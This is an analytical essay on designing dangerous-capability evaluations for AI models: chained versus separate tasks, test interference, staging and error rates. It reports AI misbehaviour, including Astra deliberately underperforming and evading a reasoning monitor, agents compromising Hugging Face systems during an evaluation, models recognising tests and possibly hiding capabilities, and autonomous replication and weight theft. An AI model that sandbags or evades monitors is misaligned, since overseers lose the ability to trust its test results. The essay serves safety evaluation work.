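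The most useful result for test design is that AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every task. They may be right, but a chain is a poor way to compare early and late uplift if few people reach the late questions. A later trial could start some participants halfway through, with the correct earlier answers, and measure how much AI helps them from there.

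Refusals also reduced the measured help. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Because the trial tested chatbots with their safeguards on, its estimate of the help they give is right for a scenario about ordinary public access but too low for one in which the attacker has a model without safeguards.

Newer systems soon surpassed these results. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer, had solved every challenge from the trial using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Each challenge took less than an hour, and all of them together cost under $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and they intervened only when a process got stuck. Both the models and the way of using them had changed since the trial, so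 the result doesn't show which change mattered more. With a system like this, a novice no longer has to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out.

### Comparing scores on parts and wholes

AISI's results from May 2026 seem to show a large gap between narrow skills and whole attacks. The narrow suite had six tasks that would take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth every time without that limit. On The Last Ones, the 32-step range, it finished only three of ten runs.

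It is tempting to conclude that GPT-5.5 had all the skills but couldn't combine them. The two results differ in too many ways to establish this:

| | Six longest narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | About 8 to 12 hours each | About 20 hours |
| Token limit | 2.5 million per task | 100 million per run |
| Setting | Self-contained systems | A network of about 20 machines |
| Number of scenarios | Six | One |

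The expert times are also rough, because AISI had few human timings for the six longest tasks and relied partly on estimates. Another six tasks of the same length could have been much harder.

Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If a model had a constant chance of failure per hour of expert time, finishing a 20-hour task 30% of the time would imply finishing a ten-hour task about 55% of the time. GPT-5.5 did far better than that on the narrow tasks. The remaining difference could come from planning, working across many machines, or one unusually hard step in the range that none of the six tasks resembled. The token limit is larger for the range, but all 32 steps have to share it.

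A controlled comparison would use the same range in both formats. Testers would run it as a chain, then run each step separately from a correct starting state, with the same model, tools and token budget per step. If the product of the separate success rates was much higher than the chain's completion rate, the difference would measure how much the model's success rate drops when it has to do the steps in sequence.

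Comparing several models on both formats gives somewhat better evidence, because the formats then differ in the same way for every model. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, but only like the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Models with similar narrow scores can perform differently in a range, so narrow scores don't capture everything that matters there. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the two open models, which could have hurt their results more in long runs than in short ones.

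The gap can also disappear as models improve. AISI reported that two OpenAI models now solve even the harder range, Zero Energy, in every completed run.

### When one capability is missing

Separate tests can support an argument that a model is safe, because failing a single test may be enough to rule out a harm. If a harm requires a capability the model lacks, the model can't cause that harm. AISI argues more cautiously that, under its breakdown of replication, a model that can't perform all the tasks in RepliBench probably can't replicate autonomously.

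The logic is sound, but the conclusion can still be wrong if the model has the capability or the harm doesn't require it.

A failed test is weaker evidence of a missing capability when models sometimes avoid tasks, as they did in RepliBench. The failure may also depend on something that developers are about to improve. AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially because developers had released better image generators since its tests. A safety argument that relied on that one failure could have become invalid with the next release.

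It is harder to be sure that a capability is necessary. The identity check stops a model from opening an ordinary bank account, but not from handling cryptocurrency, which the tested models could already do. AISI also notes that human helpers could get a model past the check. RepliBench treats obtaining the weights as one of four necessary capabilities, but *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) deliberately leaves it out of its threshold for autonomous replication, because somebody may already have leaked or stolen the weights. A model that can't steal its own weights could therefore still meet that threshold.

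The testers may also have found the wrong bottleneck. In RAND's trial, novices almost never finished the harder challenges even with AI, which could have suggested that they were safe to ignore. If their main obstacle was putting the advice into practice, an agent that runs the commands removes it without the novices learning anything. In that case, a test of the chatbots' cyber knowledge would have missed the obstacle.

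Before relying on a missing capability to rule out an attack, testers can ask what the attacker in the risk scenario could use instead: a ready-made tool, a paid service, a stolen file or another person. They can then supply that substitute and run the remaining steps. A failure even with the substitute is much better evidence that something else in the scenario blocks the attack. If the scenario is about a model acting without human help, accomplices don't count, but tools and services the model could buy do.

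### When every part succeeds

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model can carry out a whole attack because it passed a test of every part. AISI says it does not draw this conclusion from RepliBench. It notes that a model replicating in the real world would have to complete several actions in sequence without being noticed, while the test tasks are simplified versions of those actions.

High success rates on many parts of a task can still multiply to a low success rate for the whole, which is one reason for caution. If "passing" a part means only a pass@10 score above 50%, the chance of completing every part in a row could be close to zero.

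Separate tasks leave some skills untested, even if a model scores perfectly on all of them. Each task is given in the instructions, so the model never has to decide what to do next. It also doesn't have to notice that information from an hour ago has become useful, or save part of its budget for later. The ranges in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* test these skills because a model has to chain different capabilities over a long sequence of actions. The steps can also interact, as in the Firefox test, where choosing the best flaw seems to have led Sonnet 4.6 to one it couldn't exploit.

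Designers can measure some of this without building a full range. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* lists the ability to recognise that a strategy is failing and adopt another as a separate requirement, alongside making money and acquiring computing power. To test that ability, designers might give a model a plan that cannot work and a goal that it can reach another way. To test whether a model can join steps, they can run two steps separately and then one after the other. If the model succeeds 80% of the time at each step separately, it should complete both in sequence about 64% of the time. If it completes both in only 40% of 50 runs, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation and joining the steps is probably difficult for the model.

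In most cases, Gekker and colleagues recommend combining tests that range in scope from a specific sub-capability to a full operation. Testing the full operation also helps check the list of sub-capabilities it is thought to require. If a model completes the operation but fails the test of a supposedly necessary sub-capability, it has found another route, and the designers need to change their list.

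## Putting several tests to a model in one session

Tests give independent results only if the work on one doesn't affect another. Testers can put several problems in one prompt and ask for all the answers together. They can give the problems one after another, in the same conversation or on the same computer. Or they can give each problem its own session, with an empty context and a clean machine.

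Unless each test starts in a fresh session, one test can affect the next in four ways, even if the tasks don't depend on each other. The earlier problems and answers are still in the model's context, and the computer may still hold files the model created. An agent with stored memory may apply lessons from one task to another. And if the tests share a token budget, the tokens the model uses on the first aren't available for the second.

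In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) compared all three arrangements using 400 olympiad mathematics problems. In the conversation arrangement, they scored only the second problem, which was unrelated to the first.

| Model | Fresh session | Second in a conversation | Two in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.0% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 71.0% | 52.8% |
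| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 69.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 72.8% | 65.0% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 3 points in the conversation and 13 points with two problems in one prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell by about 4 and 6 points, respectively. With 400 problems, chance could explain a gap of two or three points for a single model, but not Gemma's 20-point loss. Gemma trails Kimi by 2 points in fresh sessions and by 12 when two problems share a prompt, so the arrangement can change how two models compare.

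The models also reasoned less about the same problem when it appeared alongside other tasks. Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on a science question when the question came second in a conversation, though its accuracy hardly changed. Rodionov and colleagues found that when another model, Qwen3-32B, worked through mathematics problems, most of the cut came after it had reached a first answer. It was mainly skipping its checks, which is harmless on an easy problem but hurts performance on a hard one.

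### Several problems in one prompt

Researchers first combined problems to save money. *Batch Prompting* (2023) proposed putting b questions in each prompt, which cuts the number of calls for N questions from N to N/b. A thousand questions in batches of five need 200 calls. Early studies mostly used simple tasks, such as classifying text, and found that models performed well.

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models harder problems from seven benchmarks, with up to 12 problems per prompt. The results below compare school arithmetic (GSM8K), with three to 12 problems per prompt, and competition mathematics (AIME24), with two to five.

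| Model | Arithmetic, alone | Arithmetic, together | Competition, alone | Competition, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 93.9% | 79.2% | 34.1% |
| o4-mini | 93.7% | 93.1% | 73.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 26.6% |

Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference, so lack of space doesn't explain the losses. DeepSeek-R1 often skipped questions. A skipped question, like an unreached step in a chain, doesn't show that the model would have failed it.

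Those models date from early 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) combined only problems that a model had solved in all three attempts when given each problem alone. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points when ten of the science questions among these shared a prompt. In a separate comparison using the whole question set, with six questions per prompt, it lost only 0.9 points.

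In the open-weight models, the amount of reasoning per problem shrank in a regular way:

reasoning with k problems ÷ reasoning alone ≈ k^m

The typical value of m was −0.54, so a model given ten problems together spent about 29% as much reasoning on each as it would have on that problem alone. Reasoning fell by roughly the same share on long and short problems, but models usually still solved the short ones and often failed the long ones. They did no worse on questions that needed little reasoning, such as simple factual ones.

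Testers can't correct for this by adding a few points to every score, because the loss falls on different problems for different models. Li and colleagues found that accuracy losses on individual problems correlated at only 0.24 on average between models, compared with 0.81 for the same model given different numbers of problems.

Models do worse on very large batches even when the items are trivial. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models up to 2,000 items, such as film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and asked for a total count. Performance declined slowly up to about 100 items and later collapsed, with success rates below 20% at 2,000. These rates may overstate the problem, because only an exact total counted as a success. A model that classified each item correctly 99.9% of the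 time, independently, would get all 2,000 right in only 14% of runs. Some answers also counted as failures because the researchers' software could not read them.

The effect of question order also appears to depend on difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that shuffling the simple items made little difference to their results. Pan and colleagues found that, with hard problems, models did better on questions near the start of the prompt, and better overall when the easier questions came first.

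A shared token budget makes position matter more. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models "exams" of five, ten or 20 mathematics questions, with one budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, largely regardless of how many points each was worth. Five open-weight models, which the researchers ran themselves, did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams but 40% in the long ones. As in a chain, a low score on the last question might only mean that the model had run out of tokens.

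### What earlier tasks leave behind

How an earlier task in a conversation affects performance on a later one depends on the model and on both tasks. *LLM Task Interference* (2024) found that the task switches that made performance worse differed between models, and that larger models could be affected too.

An irrelevant remark earlier in a session can change what a model does. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door and an up-to-date list of which keys worked. The model could open the door immediately or first inspect a key, which would only give it information already on the list. With no earlier conversation, it inspected a key first in 14 of 48 sessions. When the session began with a remark that penguins are birds and the reply "Understood", it never inspected a key first.

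The model opened the door every time, so the change would have shown up in a test of whether agents check before they act, but not in a test of success alone. The effect also depended on the set-up. In a later version with four doors, the model never inspected first, with or without the remark.

Leftover files can do more damage than leftover conversation. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started five coding agents from the state an earlier agent had left behind after wrongly declaring the same task finished. On tasks in code repositories, the agents' success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than from a clean start, and their ranking reversed. The agents tended to trust the inherited work, and in most failed runs exactly the same checks were failing at the end as at the beginning. Testers create roughly the same situation when they repeat a task without resetting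 the machine. Files from an unrelated task would probably do less harm.

What an earlier run leaves behind can also help a later one, as when one model built on another's progress in tests by Sperisen and colleagues. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites a case from AISI in which an agent left instructions and files that later runs found and used.

Stored memory can carry an effect into a new session even if the conversation and files are gone. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), lessons that an agent saved from one family of tasks made it worse at others. Limiting each lesson to the family it came from prevented this.

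### Fresh sessions, random order and balanced order

The simplest remedy is a fresh session for every test. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks, starts a new software container for each task and destroys it afterwards. If the agent's memory is stored outside the container, testers have to clear it separately.

Evaluators also have to make sure that nothing from the earlier run is still in progress. Casheekar and Tangirala replayed a fixed script in which one run asked a shared service to change a value and ended before the change took effect. The late change altered the next run's result in all 150 pairs of runs with a delay, but in none when the researchers waited for the change to finish, restored the old value and checked it. They chose the delays themselves, so the results don't show how common the problem is. They also reviewed ten public benchmarks and found explicit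 evidence that runs were separate in only three, which did not include Cybench.

Tests on the live internet are even harder to separate. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a forum post about an Anthropic report, points out that some commercial websites turn search queries into permanent public pages. A later run can therefore find traces of an earlier run's searches, even if it starts on a clean machine.

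If several tests have to share a session, testers can at least vary the order. Suppose a model would score 60% on each of tests A, B and C in fresh sessions. In one case, it scores 5 points lower on whichever test comes second and 10 points lower on whichever comes third. In the other, position doesn't matter, but taking test A lowers the model's score on the next test by 12 points.

| Plan | Scores on A, B, C if later tests suffer | Scores on A, B, C if A harms the next test |
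|---|---|---|
| Fresh sessions | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 60 |
| Always ABC | 60, 55, 50 | 60, 48, 60 |
| ABC, BCA and CAB equally often | 55, 55, 55 | 60, 52, 60 |
| All six orders equally often | 55, 55, 55 | 60, 56, 56 |

With the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, each test takes each position equally often, which removes the false difference between the tests in the first case. These orders don't remove it in the second case, because B comes directly after A in two of the three and C never does. With all six orders, B and C come directly after A equally often, but A still looks better than both because it can never come after itself.

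Pan and colleagues used a larger version of the three-order design. Each question appeared once in every position but, except when it came first, it always followed the same question. Their averages therefore give every position equal weight, but the score on any one question could partly reflect the question before it.

Random order gives the same result on average as using all six orders, but a small number of sessions can end up unbalanced. In six sessions with random orders, there is a 9% chance that test A never comes first. Balancing the orders avoids this, and doesn't always require using every possible order. Four tests have 24 possible orders, but ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB are enough to put each test in each position once and directly after every other test once.

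No test order brings the average in the first case back to 60%. Balancing the order is enough to show which capability is stronger, but not whether a capability has reached a threshold of, say, 58%. For that, testers need a fresh session for each test or good evidence that sharing a session doesn't distort the scores.

Such evidence is expensive. If a model succeeds about 60% of the time, testers would need about 770 independent attempts in each arrangement to estimate the difference in success rates with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The savings from combining tests can also be misleading. In tests of eight models by Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, putting six random science questions in one prompt cut the tokens per question by an average of 61%, but much of that saving was reasoning the models needed, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

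### Recognising a test after several others

Another worry about shared sessions is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, for example by being more careful or hiding what it can do.

Models can often tell when they are being tested, but they don't always say so. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that 12 models distinguished tests from ordinary use with an AUROC above 0.75, on material from 13 benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found signs of recognition in the internal activity of all of them, but these signs only partly matched what the models wrote. Models can also recognize a test partway through a task, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes for one long search.

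None of these results compares a model's first test with its tenth, so they don't settle whether a run of similar tests makes recognition more likely, but there is good reason to expect it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of recognising each test. If every test has a fresh session, the model recognises 10% of them on average. If ten tests share a session and the model remembers what it has noticed, it has a 65% chance of knowing by the last test that it is being tested, and on average it knows this during 41% of the tests. The true figure could be lower if similar tests all contain the same clue, which the model spots either at once or never. It could be higher if the repetition is itself a clue, since few ordinary users ask for ten unrelated puzzles in a row.

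To measure whether earlier tests make a model more likely to recognize that it is being tested, testers could give the same test first in some sessions and tenth in others, and compare the signs of recognition. Reading the model's internal activity would be better than asking it after every test whether it thinks it is being tested, because the question itself suggests that it is.

### When a shared session is the right choice

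Sometimes testers want to measure interference too. If, in the risk scenario, an attacker works with one AI assistant for a week, the assistant has to switch between tasks, remember what it learned days earlier and ignore what no longer matters. Testing each capability in a fresh session would remove these difficulties, which might cause the assistant to fail in the real scenario.

Memory benchmarks use this design. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), a model must retain a personal fact through 38 further sessions of conversation before it is asked a question that depends on that fact. The benchmark records separately whether the fact was available to the model when it answered and whether the model applied it, so testers can tell a failure to remember from a failure to use the memory. *PERMA* (2026) sets some tasks directly after the relevant events and others after sessions on unrelated subjects.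 The difference between the two scores measures how much the interruption lowers performance.

Testers can make the same comparison for other capabilities by running each task both in a fresh session and in the sequence that the scenario calls for, and reporting the difference as a separate measurement. A model that scores well only in fresh sessions has the skills but loses some of them when it does several tasks in one session. An attacker who knew this could open a new session for each task.

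Results from the same session don't count as independent. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend modelling the connection between runs or treating the connected series as one observation. Ten sessions of 20 tasks produce 200 results, but if results within a session have a correlation of 0.2, the estimated average success rate is only about as precise as one based on 42 independent results.

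## Running tests in stages or all at once

After settling the tasks and sessions, designers must decide whether to run the tests in stages, using early results to choose later tests, or all at once. Staging lets a team give every model a cheap test and reserve its biologists or security experts for the models that do well on it. However, a mistake in an early test can lead the team to stop before running a better one.

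### From comparison to simulation

The Frontier Model Forum describes three types of assessment, which differ in cost and in what testers must assume when the result is reassuring.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model, mostly on automated benchmarks, with one that the developer has already judged. It can support a release if the new model is less capable than one that was safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that was safe with safeguards and will get similar ones. Any mistake in judging the older model carries over to the new one. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judges the model partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5.

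A bottleneck assessment tests for a capability that experts think most attackers lack. If novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they can't carry out laboratory procedures, testers measure whether novices can complete them with the model's help. A poor result is reassuring only if the experts are right that this capability is a bottleneck.

A threat simulation assessment covers a large part of the attack in a safe setting. For example, testers might ask novices to work through a harmless version of the main steps, giving half the novices access to the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. Testers don't have to guess in advance which step is the bottleneck. The Forum warns that these studies are extremely resource-intensive and suggests that developers might run them periodically, instead of for each release, and apply the results to similar models.

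In the Forum's sequence, a comparison is usually enough for a model well below the frontier, and more resource-intensive assessments follow only if a less intensive one is inconclusive. The distinction between a bottleneck assessment and a simulation is not always precise.

Developers don't always follow this order. One reason to depart from it is that the later, more demanding tests can improve the earlier, simpler ones. A simulation can show which score on a bottleneck test corresponds to real help for an attacker. Testers need to know this before they set the test's threshold, but a team that strictly follows the sequence learns it last.

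Comparing each model only with the previous one can also miss gradual increases. Suppose a developer accepts any model that scores no more than 2 points above its predecessor. After ten releases, the newest model could score 20 points above the last thoroughly tested one without any single comparison exceeding the limit. According to the Forum, many developers set a rise in performance or a period of time that triggers a fuller assessment, however far the model seems to be from a threshold. The performance trigger catches gradual increases only if developers measure the rise from the last thoroughly tested model.

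### Combining two imperfect tests

Doctors face the same problem when they combine diagnostic tests, and the terms they use to describe errors also apply to AI evaluations. A test is positive if it flags a model as having a dangerous capability. Its sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that test positive, and its specificity is the share of models without the capability that test negative.

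Suppose a cheap screen has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and a second, more expensive test has 90% for both. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake on one makes a mistake on the other no more likely. If testers flag a model only when both tests are positive:

sensitivity = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

specificity = 1 − 0.30 × 0.10 = 97%

If they flag a model when either test is positive:

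sensitivity = 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5%

specificity = 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%

Flagging a model only if both tests are positive prevents most false alarms but misses more dangerous models than either test would alone. Flagging it if either test is positive misses almost no dangerous models but also flags more than a third of the harmless ones.

The Forum's sequence uses the first rule, because a reassuring result at any stage can end the programme. Each extra stage therefore lowers sensitivity. Adding even a good test, such as a simulation with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would bring the whole programme to 77% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

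Medical writers often call the "both" rule serial testing and the "either" rule parallel testing. These names make it easy to confuse the rule with the schedule, but a team can test in stages whichever rule it uses. Only models that the screen flags need the second test under the "both" rule, and only models that the screen clears need it under the "either" rule. The verdicts are the same as if the team had given both tests to every model, so testing in stages can reduce the number of tests without changing the errors, which depend on the rule.

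The table applies both rules to 1,000 imaginary models, of which 200 have the capability.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged (of 200) | Harmless models flagged (of 800) | Second tests, staged | Second tests, concurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 190 | 240 | None | None |
| Both positive | 171 | 24 | 430 | 1,000 |
| Either positive | 199 | 296 | 570 | 1,000 |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged models that really have the capability, so unlike specificity, it depends on how common the capability is. Under the "both" rule in the table, precision is 171 out of 195, or 88%. If only 20 of the 1,000 models had the capability, the same tests would have a precision of 37%. A developer therefore can't assume that precision measured on frontier models will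 hold for a batch of small models, where the capability may be rarer.

### Errors that both tests share

These gains depend on the two tests making independent errors, which is often untrue when both test the same model. If the errors instead overlap as much as possible, the second test misses every dangerous model that the screen misses, and the screen wrongly flags every harmless model that the second test wrongly flags.

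| Rule | Independent errors: sensitivity, specificity | Overlapping errors: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 85.5%, 97% | 90%, 90% |
| Either positive | 99.5%, 63% | 95%, 70% |

With full overlap, the "both" rule does exactly as well as the second test alone, and the "either" rule does exactly as well as the screen alone, so running both tests gives the team no more information than running one.

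Even a small overlap in what the tests miss can greatly increase the share of dangerous models that go undetected. Suppose that for 4% of dangerous models, the testers' prompts and tools are so poor that both tests miss the capability, and that the remaining misses are independent. If each test has the same sensitivity as before, the share of dangerous models missed under the "either" rule rises about eightfold, from 0.5% to 4.1%. Adding a third test with the same poor prompts and tools would hardly reduce it.

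Refusals are another shared cause of low scores, because a model that declines to answer dangerous questions will do badly on every test that includes them, whatever it knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for four biology tests, first with refusals counted as failures and then with them counted as successes. The indicative threshold is the score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the company's High level.

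| Test | Indicative threshold | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The third result depends on how refusals are counted. Counting them all as successes gives an upper limit on what the model knows, which avoids a miss but makes false alarms more likely. OpenAI used these higher figures, which put three of the four tests above their thresholds, and treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. It also suspects that two of those three tests have become too easy to be informative.

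Deliberate underperformance would be harder to correct for. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of them with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can hide underperformance, not that it tends to do so. But a model that chose to hide a capability from the screen would presumably hide it from the second test too, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch this reliably.

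Testers can reduce the overlap by using different people, tools and kinds of task for the second test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason to bring in outside assessors. Outsiders add less if they work from the developer's prompts or can only use a version of the model that refuses.

### How OpenAI tested Astra

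OpenAI runs automated tests often and thorough ones occasionally. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve its models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, so testing has to keep pace. OpenAI runs a suite of "scalable evaluations", automated tests with indicative thresholds, on every model the framework covers. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can decide that the model has reached a capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, outside testing or a laboratory study. OpenAI also uses deep dives to check the automated tests.

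In this staged programme, the advisory group may stop after the automated tests if no score crosses its indicative threshold, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is more explicit about what the first stage can prove. Some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. Where OpenAI couldn't rule this out, it has treated the model as having reached the threshold.

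OpenAI therefore acts on an inconclusive first stage and looks for better evidence afterwards. In August 2026, for example, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

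OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score on the public benchmark of known flaws came partly from remembering them from training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a second benchmark from flaws disclosed after the end of the model's training data, which removed this cause of false alarms. If it had instead added another test based on old, public flaws, memory could have inflated both scores. OpenAI concluded from the new benchmark and expert-led tests that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released the model on 3 September with restrictions on advanced cyber work.

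The programme stopped earlier in biology. OpenAI gave Astra four tests related to its Critical level, all of which involved predicting the results of laboratory experiments. The model fell short of the indicative threshold on each, and OpenAI concluded that Critical safeguards were unnecessary. The thresholds are a weak point in this argument. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says that three of them were difficult to set and drew on a survey of 14 outside experts.

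A developer that adds safeguards after a positive first test should decide, before the second test begins, whether a negative result could lift them. OpenAI says that laboratory studies with human participants might eventually reverse its precautionary High rating in biology. If a negative result does lift the safeguards, the company is using the "both" rule again, and sensitivity in the earlier example drops from 95% to 85.5%. If a negative result could never lift them, the second test can't correct a false alarm, though it may still help OpenAI design the safeguards.

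OpenAI is also moving its checks earlier in a model's life. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate controls for research, internal use and public release.

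The Forum had given a reason for this kind of schedule in 2025. Misuse by people with few resources mostly requires a wide release, so tests for it can wait until late in development. But a model that acts on its own or deceives its testers could do harm inside the company, and skilled attackers might steal a model before release. Tests for these dangers need to run during training, however the rest of the programme is arranged.

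### Time and expert effort

The Forum estimated in April 2025 that a relative assessment takes days. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes between a few days and a couple of weeks after the test version arrives, and longer if the findings need follow-up. For Astra, 25 days passed between OpenAI's first announcement and its verdict, though the company was also strengthening its safeguards during that time.

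Simulations with human participants can take much longer. RAND's cyber trial lasted months, and newer systems soon made its results outdated. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release would often get the results after the model was out of date. This supports the Forum's suggestion of running simulations periodically.

Whether staging lengthens a programme depends on how many of the tests a model needs. Suppose a comparison takes three days, a bottleneck assessment ten and a simulation 30. A model that needs all three takes 43 days in stages, but 30 if the tests run at the same time and the decision waits for the last result. A model that needs only the comparison takes three days in stages. If the chance of going on to the next test is 40% at each stage, a staged programme takes about 12 days on average, compared with about 36 days if the chance is 90%. The two schedules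 take equally long on average when the chance is about 80%.

If the second test in the earlier table takes ten days of an expert's time, staging under the "both" rule saves 5,700 expert days across 1,000 models. Most of that saving comes from models that are unlikely to be dangerous. A developer's strongest new model will almost certainly not look safe when compared with older ones, so staging its tests saves very little and can add weeks to the evaluation. A developer could sensibly test minor updates in stages and start every test at once for a major release.

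If a release date is fixed, an early test that overruns takes time from the last test, which usually provides the strongest evidence. AISI had only limited time with Astra and couldn't complete its planned agentic tests of whether monitoring would work on the model. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI has shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4, and quotes OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, as saying that automation has helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation can make a review faster without making it worse only if the automated tests are nearly as sensitive as the slower ones they replace.

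Developers can also work on safeguards before an assessment is finished. OpenAI starts preparing them once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. The Forum describes developers who apply safeguards strong enough for any plausible result, then finish the assessment during a limited release. This shortens the delay but makes false alarms more harmful, because the safeguards also restrict harmless models. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses.

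Safety can also require testing in sequence. During an earlier cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the first results on Astra, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work with the model, and on 18 August many training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to safer environments. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. A team that runs every dangerous test at once needs containment for the worst case from the first day, while a team that starts with a cheap, low-risk test can use the result to judge how much containment the next test needs.

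### When the model changes between tests

Developers often keep training a model while testers work, so the longer a programme lasts, the more likely its later tests are to measure a different version of the model than the earlier tests did. AISI's results on two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that the difference can matter.

A concurrent programme avoids much of this problem, since every result can come from the same checkpoint. In a staged programme, the developer can freeze the model until testing ends, but this loses weeks of development. The Forum describes a less disruptive method that some developers are exploring. They test a checkpoint thoroughly, then use automated measurements to verify that later changes stay within acceptable limits. The Forum adds that these techniques are not yet reliable, so developers make conservative assumptions about how much a model might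 have changed.

Sampling error is one reason for caution. On a 200-item test where a model scores about 70%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points if the items are different for each, so a 5-point improvement could easily go unnoticed. Using the same items for both checkpoints reduces this error, but the test still measures only the skills it includes.

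If further training mostly adds capability, it may make a model dangerous after tests have cleared it, but it probably won't make a flagged model safe. When time is short, a team should therefore start by repeating the tests that cleared the model.

Outside testers may never see the released version of a model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested pre-release checkpoints of Astra, including one with its refusals largely removed. Using that checkpoint was a good way to measure the model's knowledge, but the developer still has to show that the released model is no more capable than the checkpoints tested.

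A result can also go out of date when the model stays the same, because people find better prompts and tools after release. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and the Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time. In a relative assessment, if testers cleared the reference model a year ago with weaker tools, it is no longer much reassurance that a new model is slightly less capable. They need to retest the reference model with current tools before comparing anything with it.

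### Narrow capabilities that a cheap screen misses

The main objection to staging is that a model with ordinary general abilities can still be dangerous in one area. The Forum accepts that models may score equally well on general benchmarks even when one of them has improved in a narrow area relevant to a threat. For instance, a model trained mainly on biological sequences could have poor general scores and still need close examination.

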